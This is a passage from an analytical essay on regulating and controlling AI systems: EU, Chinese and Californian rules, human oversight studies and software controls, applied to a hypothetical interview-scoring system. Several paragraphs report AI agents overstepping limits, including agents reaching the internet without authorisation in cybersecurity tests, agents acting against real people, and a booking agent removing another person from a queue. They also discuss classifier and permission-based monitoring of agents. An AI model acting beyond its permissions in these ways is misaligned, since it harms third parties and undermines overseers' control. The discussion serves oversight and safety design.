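Unlike Article 15, this table is specific enough for an engineer to start work from. The two refusal tests also work well as a pair, because a chatbot that refused every question would pass the first but fail the second. The interview system needs a similar pair, because a program that withheld every score would pass a test that only checked whether faulty transcripts were kept out of the ranking.

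Critics usually object that numeric thresholds invite box-ticking, and the Chinese tests are open to that objection. The provider assembles the question bank, so it can train the service to do well on those questions. The document requires providers to keep the bank up to date, which helps a little. The pass mark also treats all failures alike, so an insult counts as much as the disclosure of somebody's medical history. Chance also affects results near the threshold. With 1,000 questions, a service that gives acceptable answers to 89 percent of such questions would still pass about one time in six, and a provider that failed could draw another sample.

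Vague requirements lead to box-ticking, as thresholds do. The developers at the start-up that Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied saw little value in their technical documentation, and a pass mark wasn't the cause. A numerical threshold at least lets an inspector repeat the test and get a comparable result. It seems best to treat the threshold as a minimum, alongside a duty to look for failures that the test doesn't cover. However, a precise rule can still serve a bad aim, since the same method that makes a privacy rule enforceable also makes political censorship enforceable.

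Legislators can also name controls without setting numbers, at least when they target one narrow harm. The Omnibus bans AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent, as well as general image generators that foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. Its preamble lists possible safeguards, including refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, and detection of abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the harm. This gives engineers a list of controls to build and a result to achieve, but leaves open how much reduction is sufficient.

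### Frameworks that developers write themselves

California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, leaves developers to specify their own controls. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must publish a framework that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, which mitigations it applies, how it protects the model's weights from theft, and how it uses outside evaluators. The law covers catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It doesn't set the level of risk at which a developer must stop, but developers must follow the frameworks they publish, and a violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

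A reasonable argument for this approach is that nobody has decades of accident data on frontier models and the developers know most about them, so a number in a statute would probably be arbitrary and soon out of date. The weakness is that a legally cautious developer can commit to very little and still comply. Publication is supposed to counter this by letting outsiders compare frameworks, but that works only if somebody reads them and the developer cares what they think. The law has little relevance to the interview provider. Even if the provider's scoring runs on a large developer's model, that developer's framework covers catastrophic risks, not how the scoring handles accents.

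The EU uses a similar method for the most capable general-purpose models. Under its code of practice, developers write Safety and Security Frameworks, which must describe who in the company is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four responsibilities that developers must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The code was supposed to make the Act more concrete, but its measure on responsibilities needed clarification, so the Commission published this report with a detailed checklist. Following the code doesn't create a presumption of conformity with the Act. Only harmonised standards can do that, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

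| | Who sets the acceptable level | What the engineer gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU, high-risk systems** | Standards bodies, or the provider where they set none | A choice of methods, once the standards exist | Late, and levels may stay open |
| **China, generative AI services** | Official committee | Sample sizes and pass marks | Providers can prepare for the test |
| **California, frontier models** | Developer | The company's own published rules | Companies can promise little |

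### Why a certificate for the company is not enough

A provider may already have a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, published in 2023. Before issuing one, an outside auditor checks whether the organisation has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses its risks and reviews its performance. Much of the paperwork can also be used to comply with the Act. The draft of EN 18286 has an annex that shows how its clauses correspond to those of ISO/IEC 42001.

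But the certificate covers the organisation, whereas Articles 8 to 15 apply to each high-risk system. Suppose the interview provider passes its audit in March and in June releases a transcriber that gets twice as many words wrong for one accent group. The company still has its policy, committee and certificate, but the new version may breach Article 15. An auditor might find the problem at the next visit, but only if the release procedure was at fault or the auditor happened to check that release.

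The two standards also have different aims. An organisation can use ISO/IEC 42001 to pursue its own objectives, and can give a risk to its reputation as much weight as a risk to an applicant. The draft risk-management standard for the Act, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights and excludes "managing risk faced by organizations". The Commission's request allows the committee to base harmonised standards on international ones only if they are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach. Without a citation in the Official Journal, ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity.

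EN 18286 has a similar limit, even though the Commission has cited it, because it too is a standard for running an organisation. It comes closer to the individual system, since its procedures are meant to achieve compliance with the Act. But a transcriber can still fail a test even if the provider's testing procedure is excellent.

### How much risk may remain

Article 9 requires that the residual risk be judged acceptable, but the Act gives no figure for acceptable risk. The legislators left that question to the standards committee, whose draft standard also "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It instead requires providers to set their own objective criteria for acceptability.

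The draft does regulate how the provider decides. Management needs a policy for setting the criteria. The provider must set criteria for the residual risk and for the overall residual risk, and the standard has annexes on the evidence supporting these criteria and on interference with fundamental rights. An inspector could then object that the interview provider never set a criterion, or set one and ignored it, but would find it harder to object that the criterion was too lax.

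Safety engineers have a rule for this kind of decision, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), from British workplace safety law. It divides risks into three bands. Some are intolerable whatever the benefit, and some are so small that nobody needs to reduce them further. Those in between are tolerable only if the responsible party has reduced them until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The AI Act similarly bans some uses, leaves most others largely alone, and allows high-risk systems only if providers reduce the risks.

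The confidence threshold in the interview system shows how the rule works. The stricter threshold takes roughly 6 more hours of recruiters' time for each additional applicant it protects, or about €250 at €40 an hour. This is hard to call grossly disproportionate when a job is at stake, so under ALARP the employer should choose the stricter threshold. Having recruiters assess all the remaining interviews would take about another 560 hours. If they caught all 12 remaining faulty transcripts, that would be about 47 hours, or €1,900, for each one. A reasonable person could decide either way, and the employer would have little use left for the software.

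The Act's wording doesn't fit ALARP perfectly, because the phrase "as far as technically feasible" in Article 9, read literally, doesn't let providers consider cost. Other provisions suggest proportionality, for example by requiring "appropriate" measures, and a regulator that ignored cost would have to forbid almost every product. ALARP is probably the most workable reading, but until a court or the Commission confirms it, a provider that rejects a feasible safeguard as too expensive takes a legal risk.

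A second difficulty is that ALARP was developed for physical injuries, where adding up harms makes some sense. If most of those 12 applicants have the same accent, the employer can't simply cite the €1,900, because discrimination law also applies and doesn't count unequal treatment as just one more harm to weigh. It therefore matters who is harmed as well as how many people are.

What counts as acceptable also changes over time, because Article 8 refers to the state of the art. The Commission's request defines this as capability accepted as good practice, which need not include the latest experimental research. So the interview provider doesn't have to adopt a method from last month's conference paper. But once most competitors have a transcriber that makes half as many errors on accented speech, the provider will struggle to defend its old error rate as acceptable.

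### Who should write the standards

Critics argue that standards bodies are settling questions of fundamental rights that belong to legislators. For example, setting a limit on how much transcription accuracy can vary by accent in hiring requires knowing what transcribers can achieve. It also requires deciding how to divide the burden of errors between employers and groups of applicants, and engineers have no special authority on that.

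Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, took this criticism to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It complained that a few large companies dominate the drafting of AI standards and that the public can't find out whom the experts work for. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and open the minutes and working documents to the public. The group relied on rulings in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. When the group had earlier asked for the affiliations, the Commission said it had no documents showing them.

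In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission described standardisation as a private, market-driven activity based on consensus. It accepted that it must monitor the work closely and check the results. Seven of its officials follow the committee as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen reviewed all the drafts. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that falls short of the Act, and Parliament or a member state can object after citation. However, the Commission says it has no power to interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements.

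These are real safeguards, but they work best when the law is clear enough to check a standard against. The Commission can see whether a draft leaves out part of Article 14, but it can't check a limit on the accent gap against the Act, because the Act doesn't set one. The draft on risk management partly avoids the problem by not setting levels, so nobody can accuse the committee of deciding how much discrimination is acceptable. The provider then makes that decision, though it has a commercial interest in the answer and is even less accountable to the applicants than the committee is.

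The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the case record, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*. Two days later, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, had asked the Commission for improvements in how the standards organisations work. Her request supports the critics' concern about openness.

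Small firms also complain that they struggle to take part in drafting standards they will have to follow. Drafting takes years of meetings, and a large company can pay someone to attend them more easily than a ten-person start-up can. To address this, the Commission's request requires CEN and CENELEC to report on how they have helped small firms and civil society take part, and to consider small firms' costs when drafting. The Omnibus also extends some concessions for small companies, such as simpler technical documentation, to somewhat larger ones.

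Most of these measures make compliance cheaper for small firms without giving them much more say in what they must comply with. Whether that matters depends on the standard. A clause that requires written release procedures probably suits a small provider about as well as a large one, if the small provider can keep its procedures short. A clause that required 400 speakers in each of 20 accent groups would mean recording 8,000 people, which a large provider could afford but a small one might not. Because the applicants need the same protection from both, one remedy would be a shared test set, paid for by the industry or the public, so that a small provider could meet the same requirement without collecting the recordings itself.

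## What makes human oversight work as a control

Until a harmonised standard on human oversight exists, the interview provider and the employer have to work from the wording of the law. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The oversight must be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider builds the necessary measures into the system or identifies measures for the deployer to take. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them support.

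The employer has to appoint somebody suitable, and the provider has to supply a system that person can understand, overrule and stop. Neither article specifies how many errors the person must catch. Article 14 requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias. A recruiter who has attended training on this bias is aware of it, but may still accept every score. An authority could argue that such oversight isn't effective, but the Act provides no figure or test to support that argument.

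### Judging oversight by the harm it averts

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a definition that is easier to test. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when its risks require it. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The definition came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers.

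By this definition, the number of interviews recruiters review or scores they overrule is not evidence that their oversight works, because they can also make scores worse. In the running example, the confidence threshold lets 2,700 interviews through, and 30 of them have faulty transcripts. Suppose recruiters listened to all 2,700, corrected the scores of 24 faulty ones, and wrongly changed 5 percent of the good scores, or about 130. Many of those 130 might be too far from the cut-off to affect an invitation, but the employer can't tell whether the oversight helps unless it counts both the corrections and the new errors.

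Gaube and colleagues describe three goals for oversight, in increasing order of difficulty. The easiest is handover, where a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In the interview system, this happens when the program withholds a doubtful score and a recruiter assesses the interview. The recruiter doesn't have to find the problem, because the program has already flagged it. Error detection is harder because the recruiter has to notice that a normal-looking score is wrong. The hardest is synergy, where the recruiter and the software together choose better than either would alone. For that, the recruiter must overrule the wrong scores and keep the right ones.

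The employer needs to decide which of these it is relying on. If it assumes in its risk assessment that recruiters detect errors, but its procedure only requires them to assess withheld interviews, nobody is looking for the 30 faulty transcripts that got through.

Overseers also differ in how much of the system they can see. Gaube and colleagues illustrate this with a hiring system almost identical to the running example.

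| Oversight | Who does it | What they monitor | How they can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring manager | Each applicant's audio quality, accent and transcription errors | Ignore the score and assess the applicant independently |
| Systemic | Technician | Benchmarks over time, including shifts in the scores of different groups | Warn the others or stop the scoring |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Reported problems that may amount to unfairness | Warn the others, stop the scoring and suggest a solution |

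The hiring manager can hear a dog barking during an answer, but can't tell from twenty interviews that one accent group's average score has dropped by four points. The technician can see that drop but doesn't hear the barking. The compliance officer in this example relies on other people's reports, and so will miss whatever they miss.

Writing the case down helped Gaube and colleagues see that two people officially had oversight duties and each could assume the other was dealing with a problem. The written case has other weaknesses. It leaves the decision to intervene to the overseers' training, duties and discretion, so an inspector couldn't easily tell whether a manager who ignored a warning had broken a rule. It also gives the hiring manager a tool that monitors word error rates, but calculating those rates requires a correct transcript, so in live use the tool could only estimate them,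 probably from the transcriber's own confidence.

### Conditions that somebody can check

To intervene successfully, an overseer needs information, skill, time, authority and a working means of doing so. The employer can write a specification for each. The numbers here are again placeholders.

| Condition | Specification | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The review page plays the recording beside the transcript and marks doubtful words | The transcriber is confident about a wrong word, so the page doesn't mark it |
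| Skill | Every recruiter has passed a test on 20 recorded answers that include strong accents and stammering | The test is two years old and the new transcriber makes different errors |
| Time | 15 minutes per interview and at most 12 interviews a day | The manager praises whoever clears the queue fastest |
| Authority | A recruiter can overrule a score without anybody's approval | Overruling requires a written reason and accepting doesn't |
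| Means | A new score replaces the old one in every copy of the ranking before invitations go out | A hiring manager is working from a printout |

With a specification like this, an employer can work out how much staff time oversight needs. At 12 interviews a day, the 300 withheld interviews would take one recruiter 25 working days. The employer should decide whether it will pay for that time before it tells anyone that people oversee the system.

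The table leaves out the overseer's state of mind. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises an earlier argument by Sterz and colleagues that an overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions. They must have the power to change the outcome, know enough to recognise the risk, be in control of themselves (not exhausted or drunk, for instance), and intend to do the job properly. An employer can't specify good intentions, but it can avoid designing the job in a way that weakens them.

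In workshops that Faas and colleagues ran with psychologists and computer scientists, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes, check borderline cases, or pick answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. The first two approaches would also suit the recruiters, since errors near the cut-off are the most likely to wrongly deny somebody an invitation. Picking enjoyable answers may keep an overseer motivated, but the AI probably marks the easy ones correctly.

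### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Software development provides a good measurement of how well people detect errors. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes code and runs commands on its user's computer. In manual mode, it asks for permission before it runs a command. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced manual mode with "auto mode" as the default for most subscribers. In auto mode, most of these decisions are made by a classifier, a program that judges whether a command is dangerous. Anthropic published its reasons for the change in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

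The main experiment used 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. They did coding work in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

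The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, and the testers stopped only 6 of those it let through. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

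Users' everyday behaviour suggests a similar lack of attention. They approve 97 percent of permission prompts, up from the 93 percent reported in Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. That rate alone would be weak evidence of inattention, because most commands are safe and approving them is correct. But users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. The two figures don't measure the same thing, since a user can reject a safe plan because they want something else, but people seem to engage more when the decision is about what they are trying to achieve. Anthropic also reports that 62 percent of users have avoided prompts by either switching on a mode that skips permission checks or telling Claude to stop asking about shell commands.

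The experiment has important limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a developer whose own database is at risk may read the prompts more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual, so it's hard to say whether the artificial setting raised or lowered the result. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters because a tester who refused every command would have scored 100 percent and got no work done. Fatigue may not explain all of the decline during a session. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so careless testers may be over-represented among those who met the dangerous command late.

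Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. However, users choose their own mode and may choose manual approval for riskier work. A language model graded the sessions, which came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

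Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers let the agent run longer without interruption. It also chose the comparison and published the result when it announced the product change. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is too large for a moderate bias to reverse the order. But I would want someone with no stake in the product to repeat the experiment on developers' own code before treating 13.6 percent as a typical human catch rate.

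The company still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and its earlier post warned that the classifier is no "drop-in replacement for careful human review" for such changes. This advice is consistent with the experiment if careful review means reading a few important actions closely, because the experiment tested people facing dozens of prompts in the middle of other work.

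The testers seem to have met most of the conditions in the table. They could read the command, they were professionals, and they could refuse with one click. That is uncomfortable for the employer, which therefore has to measure what its recruiters catch as well as specify their working conditions. It could borrow Anthropic's method and mix known faulty transcripts into the interviews that recruiters review, along with known good ones to count false alarms. A small test would give only a rough answer. If recruiters caught 24 of 30 planted faulty transcripts, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 61 to 92 percent.

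### Where people and AI did better together

Other studies had much better results. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026, radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent when two radiologists read each scan without AI. False alarms were no more common in the AI group. Cancers found between screenings were 12 percent less common in that group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

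Fewer than one scan in a hundred shows a cancer, so rarity alone can't explain why people miss errors. The radiologists differed from Anthropic's testers in several ways that might matter. Looking for cancer was their main task rather than an interruption, and they had years of training in it. The software also helped them decide where to look by marking suspicious areas, and it rated each scan's risk so that the riskiest scans went to two radiologists and the rest to one.

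The confidence threshold similarly gives recruiters a reason to keep listening, if they know how often the transcripts it withholds are wrong. Of the 300 interviews it withholds, 90 have faulty transcripts, or nearly one in three, compared with one in 90 among the interviews it lets through.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers whose AI adviser was sometimes wrong. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, an American court can rule for the creditor by default, but its staff must first check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. In Los Angeles, staff have about four minutes per case. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 randomly chosen requests, all of which the court had granted, and found six with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment.

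In the experiment, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases after 80 minutes of training, with up to 10 minutes per case. Some worked alone. The others had an assistant that judged each requirement and cited the passages in the court files that supported its answer. The students with the assistant were correct about 94 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for those working alone, and were 25.9 percent faster. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but followed some, including in cases that students working alone got right.

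Part of the benefit came from fewer false alarms. Reviewers with the assistant correctly accepted 82 percent of the cases without minor errors, compared with 69 percent for those without it. For the gravest defects, reviewers with the assistant caught nine out of eleven, and those without it caught eight. Even the students without AI did far better on these than the court had, probably partly because they had a checklist and extra time. The comparison is rough, though, because the numbers are small and the students knew they were in a study.

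These studies provide less clear evidence of synergy. The Swedish trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so it can't show what the radiologists added to the software. In the court experiment, students with the assistant scored higher than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but only by one to three points, and Worledge and colleagues didn't find the effect statistically significant. On the seventh requirement, the students made the result slightly worse. The evidence that AI can help reviewers is therefore stronger than the evidence that reviewers improve on good AI.

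The court experiment suggests how to design the recruiter's page. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice, while explanations that pointed to checkable evidence could reduce over-reliance. In their own experiment, the largest gains came on requirements where reviewers would otherwise have had to search many pages for a fact. So next to a low score for "meets deadlines", the page should offer the ten seconds of audio in which the applicant talked about deadlines, so that the recruiter can hear the missing "not", instead of a fluent paragraph on why the score is low.

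These benefits may not last if overseers lose their skills. Gaube and colleagues warn that reliance on AI can erode the expertise people need to oversee it. A recruiter who assesses only the interviews that are difficult for the software may forget what an ordinary good answer sounds like. Scoring some ordinary interviews from scratch would help recruiters stay in practice, and the employer already needs such scores to compare recruiters with the software.

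### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Green (2021), who surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, argues that such rules can do harm by making flawed tools look acceptable. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The policies let governments use risky or controversial algorithms on the understanding that people will oversee them.
2. That protects the public only if people can actually do what the policies expect, such as recognising a wrong output and overruling it.
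3. The evidence suggests that they can't do this reliably.
4. The policies therefore leave the problems with the algorithms in place, while the overseer's presence reassures everyone that the tools are safe to use.
5. When harm occurs, the agency and the vendor can point to the overseer, which makes it easier for them to avoid responsibility.

Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. Green doesn't want to replace the overseers with full automation.

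The third step is the most open to dispute. The Swedish trial and the court experiment both came after Green's survey, and in both, people working with AI did better than people without it. Green accepts that whether better designs can make oversight work is an open empirical question. The new evidence also doesn't weaken his proposal much, because under it agencies would have to show that their particular form of oversight works, and success in reading mammograms doesn't show that recruiters can catch bad transcripts.

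One could also object to the fourth step that a law can require oversight without letting it excuse a bad tool. Article 14 is one of several requirements, so a provider can't lawfully sell an inaccurate transcriber just because a recruiter will be watching. But the provider must also judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, which depends partly on how many errors it thinks recruiters catch. Suppose a recruiter's review were the only control on the 120 faulty transcripts a year. A provider that assumes recruiters catch three quarters of them would expect 30 to remain. If recruiters catch only 13.6 percent, as Anthropic's testers did, about 104 would remain. Overestimating what recruiters catch could therefore make an unacceptable risk look acceptable, which is the mechanism Green describes. To avoid this, the risk assessment should assume a catch rate no higher than the measured one.

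Public approval is harder to transfer to the interview system, because Green is writing about governments and private employers don't ask the public to approve their software. The AI Act requires employers to inform workers' representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, and to tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them. Neither group gets a veto, and applicants usually have no representatives. Letting a staff representative refuse approval before a hiring round, as in the specification described earlier, would come somewhat closer to what Green has in mind. Public or staff review can also become a formality, particularly if reviewers get a hundred pages the day before they have to decide.

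His worry about responsibility seems to be gaining relevance. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that keeping a "human in the loop" is quickly becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States, and doubts that it is enough to preserve accountability. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can become scapegoats for failures that designers or organisations caused. The employer can guard against this by recording who set the conditions of the work. If a manager cuts the time per interview from 15 minutes to three, the employer should record the manager's name and reasons, so that a recruiter who then misses a faulty transcript isn't the only person held responsible.

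## What software controls can and cannot enforce

Recruiters don't have to notice the faulty transcripts that software stops. What a software control can stop depends largely on where in the system it acts. In the table, the interview system now includes a program that emails invitations and rejections once the recruiter has chosen.

| Where the control acts | Example | Requirement it can carry | What it depends on |
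|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Provider trains the transcriber on more speech from a neglected accent group | Limit on the accent gap | Recordings that resemble the applicants' speech |
| Input and output filters | Recording page rejects noisy audio, and a gate withholds doubtful scores | No ranking based on a faulty transcript | A measurable sign of the fault |
| Access and permissions | Scoring model cannot send email | Only a recruiter can reject an applicant | A complete list of routes to the action |
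| Logging and monitoring | Program alerts a technician when a group's average score shifts | Staff discover faults within a week | Someone who reads the alert and understands it |
| Stop and rollback | Technician switches off scoring and restores the previous transcriber | Harm stops spreading after discovery | A working older version, and effects that somebody can undo |

The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards by stage into training, deployment and post-deployment. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from August 2026, adds tests before release, because their results shape the release conditions and the design of the other safeguards. A test doesn't control anything by itself, but it becomes a control when the provider's release program blocks every version that fails.

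Training changes what a model tends to do, so it can lower an error rate but can't guarantee how the model will treat any one applicant. Bengio and colleagues note that even a model trained on perfect feedback can fail in situations it hasn't met. Real feedback also contains human errors and biases. A scoring model trained on past recruiters' ratings would learn their personal tastes as well as their judgement.

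Filters, such as the interview gate, act on individual cases. Bengio and colleagues consider content filters very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though they require extra computing.

Access limits work even when nobody recognises an error. If the scoring model can't send email, it can't reject anybody, however wrong its scores are. These limits usually fail because someone overlooked a way around them, such as the spreadsheet that the recruiter exported too early. Strict limits also rule out some uses, since an agent that has to act in the outside world can't do its job in a sealed environment.

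Monitoring can work technically and still lead to action too late. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give an example from OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. In late May 2026, staff saw AI agents accessing the internet without authorisation but didn't recognise the wider risk. The tests continued until security monitoring triggered a broader investigation on 19 July.

Stopping a system requires someone willing to accept the consequences. Britain's AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after agents in one of them acted against real people. It was ready to resume most testing by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests.

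A harder limit on rollback is that restoring earlier software doesn't always undo what the newer version did. Lu and Bengio also describe an Australian who asked an AI agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent removed the person at the front of the queue. The user immediately told it to reverse this, but it couldn't restore the reservation. Similarly, the provider may need only minutes to reinstall last month's transcriber, but an applicant who was sent a rejection email may have taken another job by then.

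### Fixed rules and learned classifiers

In the interview gate, a learned model estimates confidence, and a fixed rule withholds every score below a set value.

A fixed rule always gives the same answer to the same input. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) treats this as essential, because otherwise the same case could get different decisions on different runs and nobody could verify the audit log. Engineers can also read the rule and test it on borderline cases. But it covers only the problems its author thought of. A rule that withholds any transcript with more than five words marked inaudible won't catch a missing "not" if the transcriber left the word out without marking it.

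The provider could train a classifier on thousands of recordings that people have marked as well or badly transcribed. It might then catch kinds of fault that nobody had listed, but it would also make mistakes that can't be listed in advance. Even Anthropic's classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands.

Designers can combine fixed rules with learned components, using each where it works best. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) describes a gateway that sorts an agent's requests by type of action, sensitivity and risk. It sends requests covered by a clear policy to fixed rules, and those that depend on context or purpose to a slower, more expensive learned component. In the interview system, a fixed rule can enforce "no rejection without a recruiter's decision", but checking whether a transcript misstates an answer requires a classifier or a person.

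Even rule-based systems offer strong guarantees only if the policy they enforce is correct, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out. The gate can enforce its threshold perfectly and still release a transcript that is wrong despite high confidence. The program that applies the rule may also contain errors. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems for AI agents, found that none of the systems it covers, including twelve with deterministic enforcement, proves its enforcement correct.

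Software also needs the facts that a rule depends on, and it may not have them. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic as office assistants on 120 cases in which the user meant no harm. In half of them, doing what the user asked would break a company policy, but nothing the model could see revealed this. For example, a user asks the assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the folder's three files has a harmless title but contains pay guidance that only HR and managers may read. The models broke the policy in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases.

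Wu and Gong then compared two outside checks. A filter that looked only at the content judged 68.8 percent of cases correctly. A checker with access to the company's records on people and documents judged 93 percent correctly. It applied each proposed action to a copy of the records, tested the result against seven rules, and allowed the action, blocked it or asked for clarification. The comparison somewhat favours the checker, because Wu and Gong wrote both the cases and the checker and supplied the records it needed. Many companies keep worse records. But the difference is large, and it matters for the interview system because an email program that sees only the ranking can't tell whether a recruiter has assessed a withheld interview.

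### Separating suggestions from permissions

When Wu and Gong wrote the policies into the models' instructions, the violation rate fell from 95.3 to 40.7 percent. That is a big improvement, but still too many failures for a reliable control. The model can violate an instruction because it is only one of the inputs that affect what the model does next, whereas a permission enforced by separate software applies whatever the model produces.

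*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) therefore proposes that the model only suggest actions and that an external policy authorise them. Low-risk actions could go ahead automatically. Medium-risk actions would need confirmation from a person who is shown the evidence, and high-risk actions would need an independent check. In Lu and Bengio's similar design, one component plans and proposes actions, while another, the harness, controls the tools and permissions. The harness can permit an action, add conditions, request a new plan, refer the decision to a person or fall back to a safe state.

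In the interview system, the scoring model would produce a suggested score, and the gate would control whether it may enter the ranking. The email program would send a rejection only after checking that a recruiter's decision is on record. The provider could then replace the scoring model without anyone having to reassess what the scoring model can do to applicants.

Whoever sets the permissions should not benefit from loosening them. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) proposes two tiers, in which the owner of the data sets the maximum and the builder of an agent can narrow it but not widen it. The employer could then rule out automatic rejections, and no later setting by the provider could bring them back.

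How certain a system must be before it acts can also depend on what is at stake. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) describes an agent that acts alone inside an authorised area, asks at its boundary, and escalates or abstains outside it. When the system can only estimate whether an action is authorised, more severe actions require a higher probability that they are. A program might need little certainty to remind an applicant to finish a recording, but a great deal to mark an application as withdrawn.

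Separation is limited because a permission check can't assess the quality of a permitted suggestion. The gate can confirm that a score lies between 0 and 100, comes from an approved version and rests on a high-confidence transcript, but it can't detect that an applicant who got 62 deserved 71. If recruiters accept every score, as tired reviewers tend to, the wrong score decides the outcome even though every permission check worked.

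### Why "guardrail" is too vague a word

Companies and politicians tend to call all these controls "guardrails". The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which announces a paper on AI guardrails, suggests that this view may be too simple and turns to safety engineering for more specific ways of controlling risk. British MPs use the word broadly in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which discusses incident reporting, liability and protection for whistleblowers.

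A guardrail on a road stops a car that has already left its lane, but in software the word can refer to several different controls. An engineer asked to add "guardrails" to the interview system could build the gate, add a line to the scoring model's instructions or put a warning on the ranking page, and reasonably claim that any of these met the request.

The York paper uses the hierarchy of risk controls, in which removing a hazard ranks above warning people about it. For the faulty transcript, such a ranking might run as follows:

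1. Remove the hazard. Applicants type their answers, so there is no transcript to get wrong.
2. Replace its source. The provider switches to a transcriber that makes fewer errors on the applicants' accents.
3. Put a barrier in the way. The gate withholds doubtful scores.
4. Rely on a procedure. Recruiters listen to a sample of recordings.
5. Warn. The ranking page carries a notice that transcripts may contain errors.

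Controls near the top of the list require less of people each time they are used. The notice works only if every recruiter reads it, still remembers it at the fortieth applicant and acts on it, whereas typed answers require no vigilance. The notice is also the cheapest control on the list and the easiest to show an auditor, so it is worth asking what else the provider considered.

Removing one hazard can create another, so the ranking can't be applied as a formula. Typed answers put some applicants with dyslexia at a disadvantage and don't show how an applicant speaks, which matters for a telephone job. A compromise would be to show applicants their transcripts and let them correct errors before scoring. They know what they said, and each has only one transcript to check. Some would also improve their answers, so a recruiter would need to compare any larger change with the recording.

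### A complete control specification

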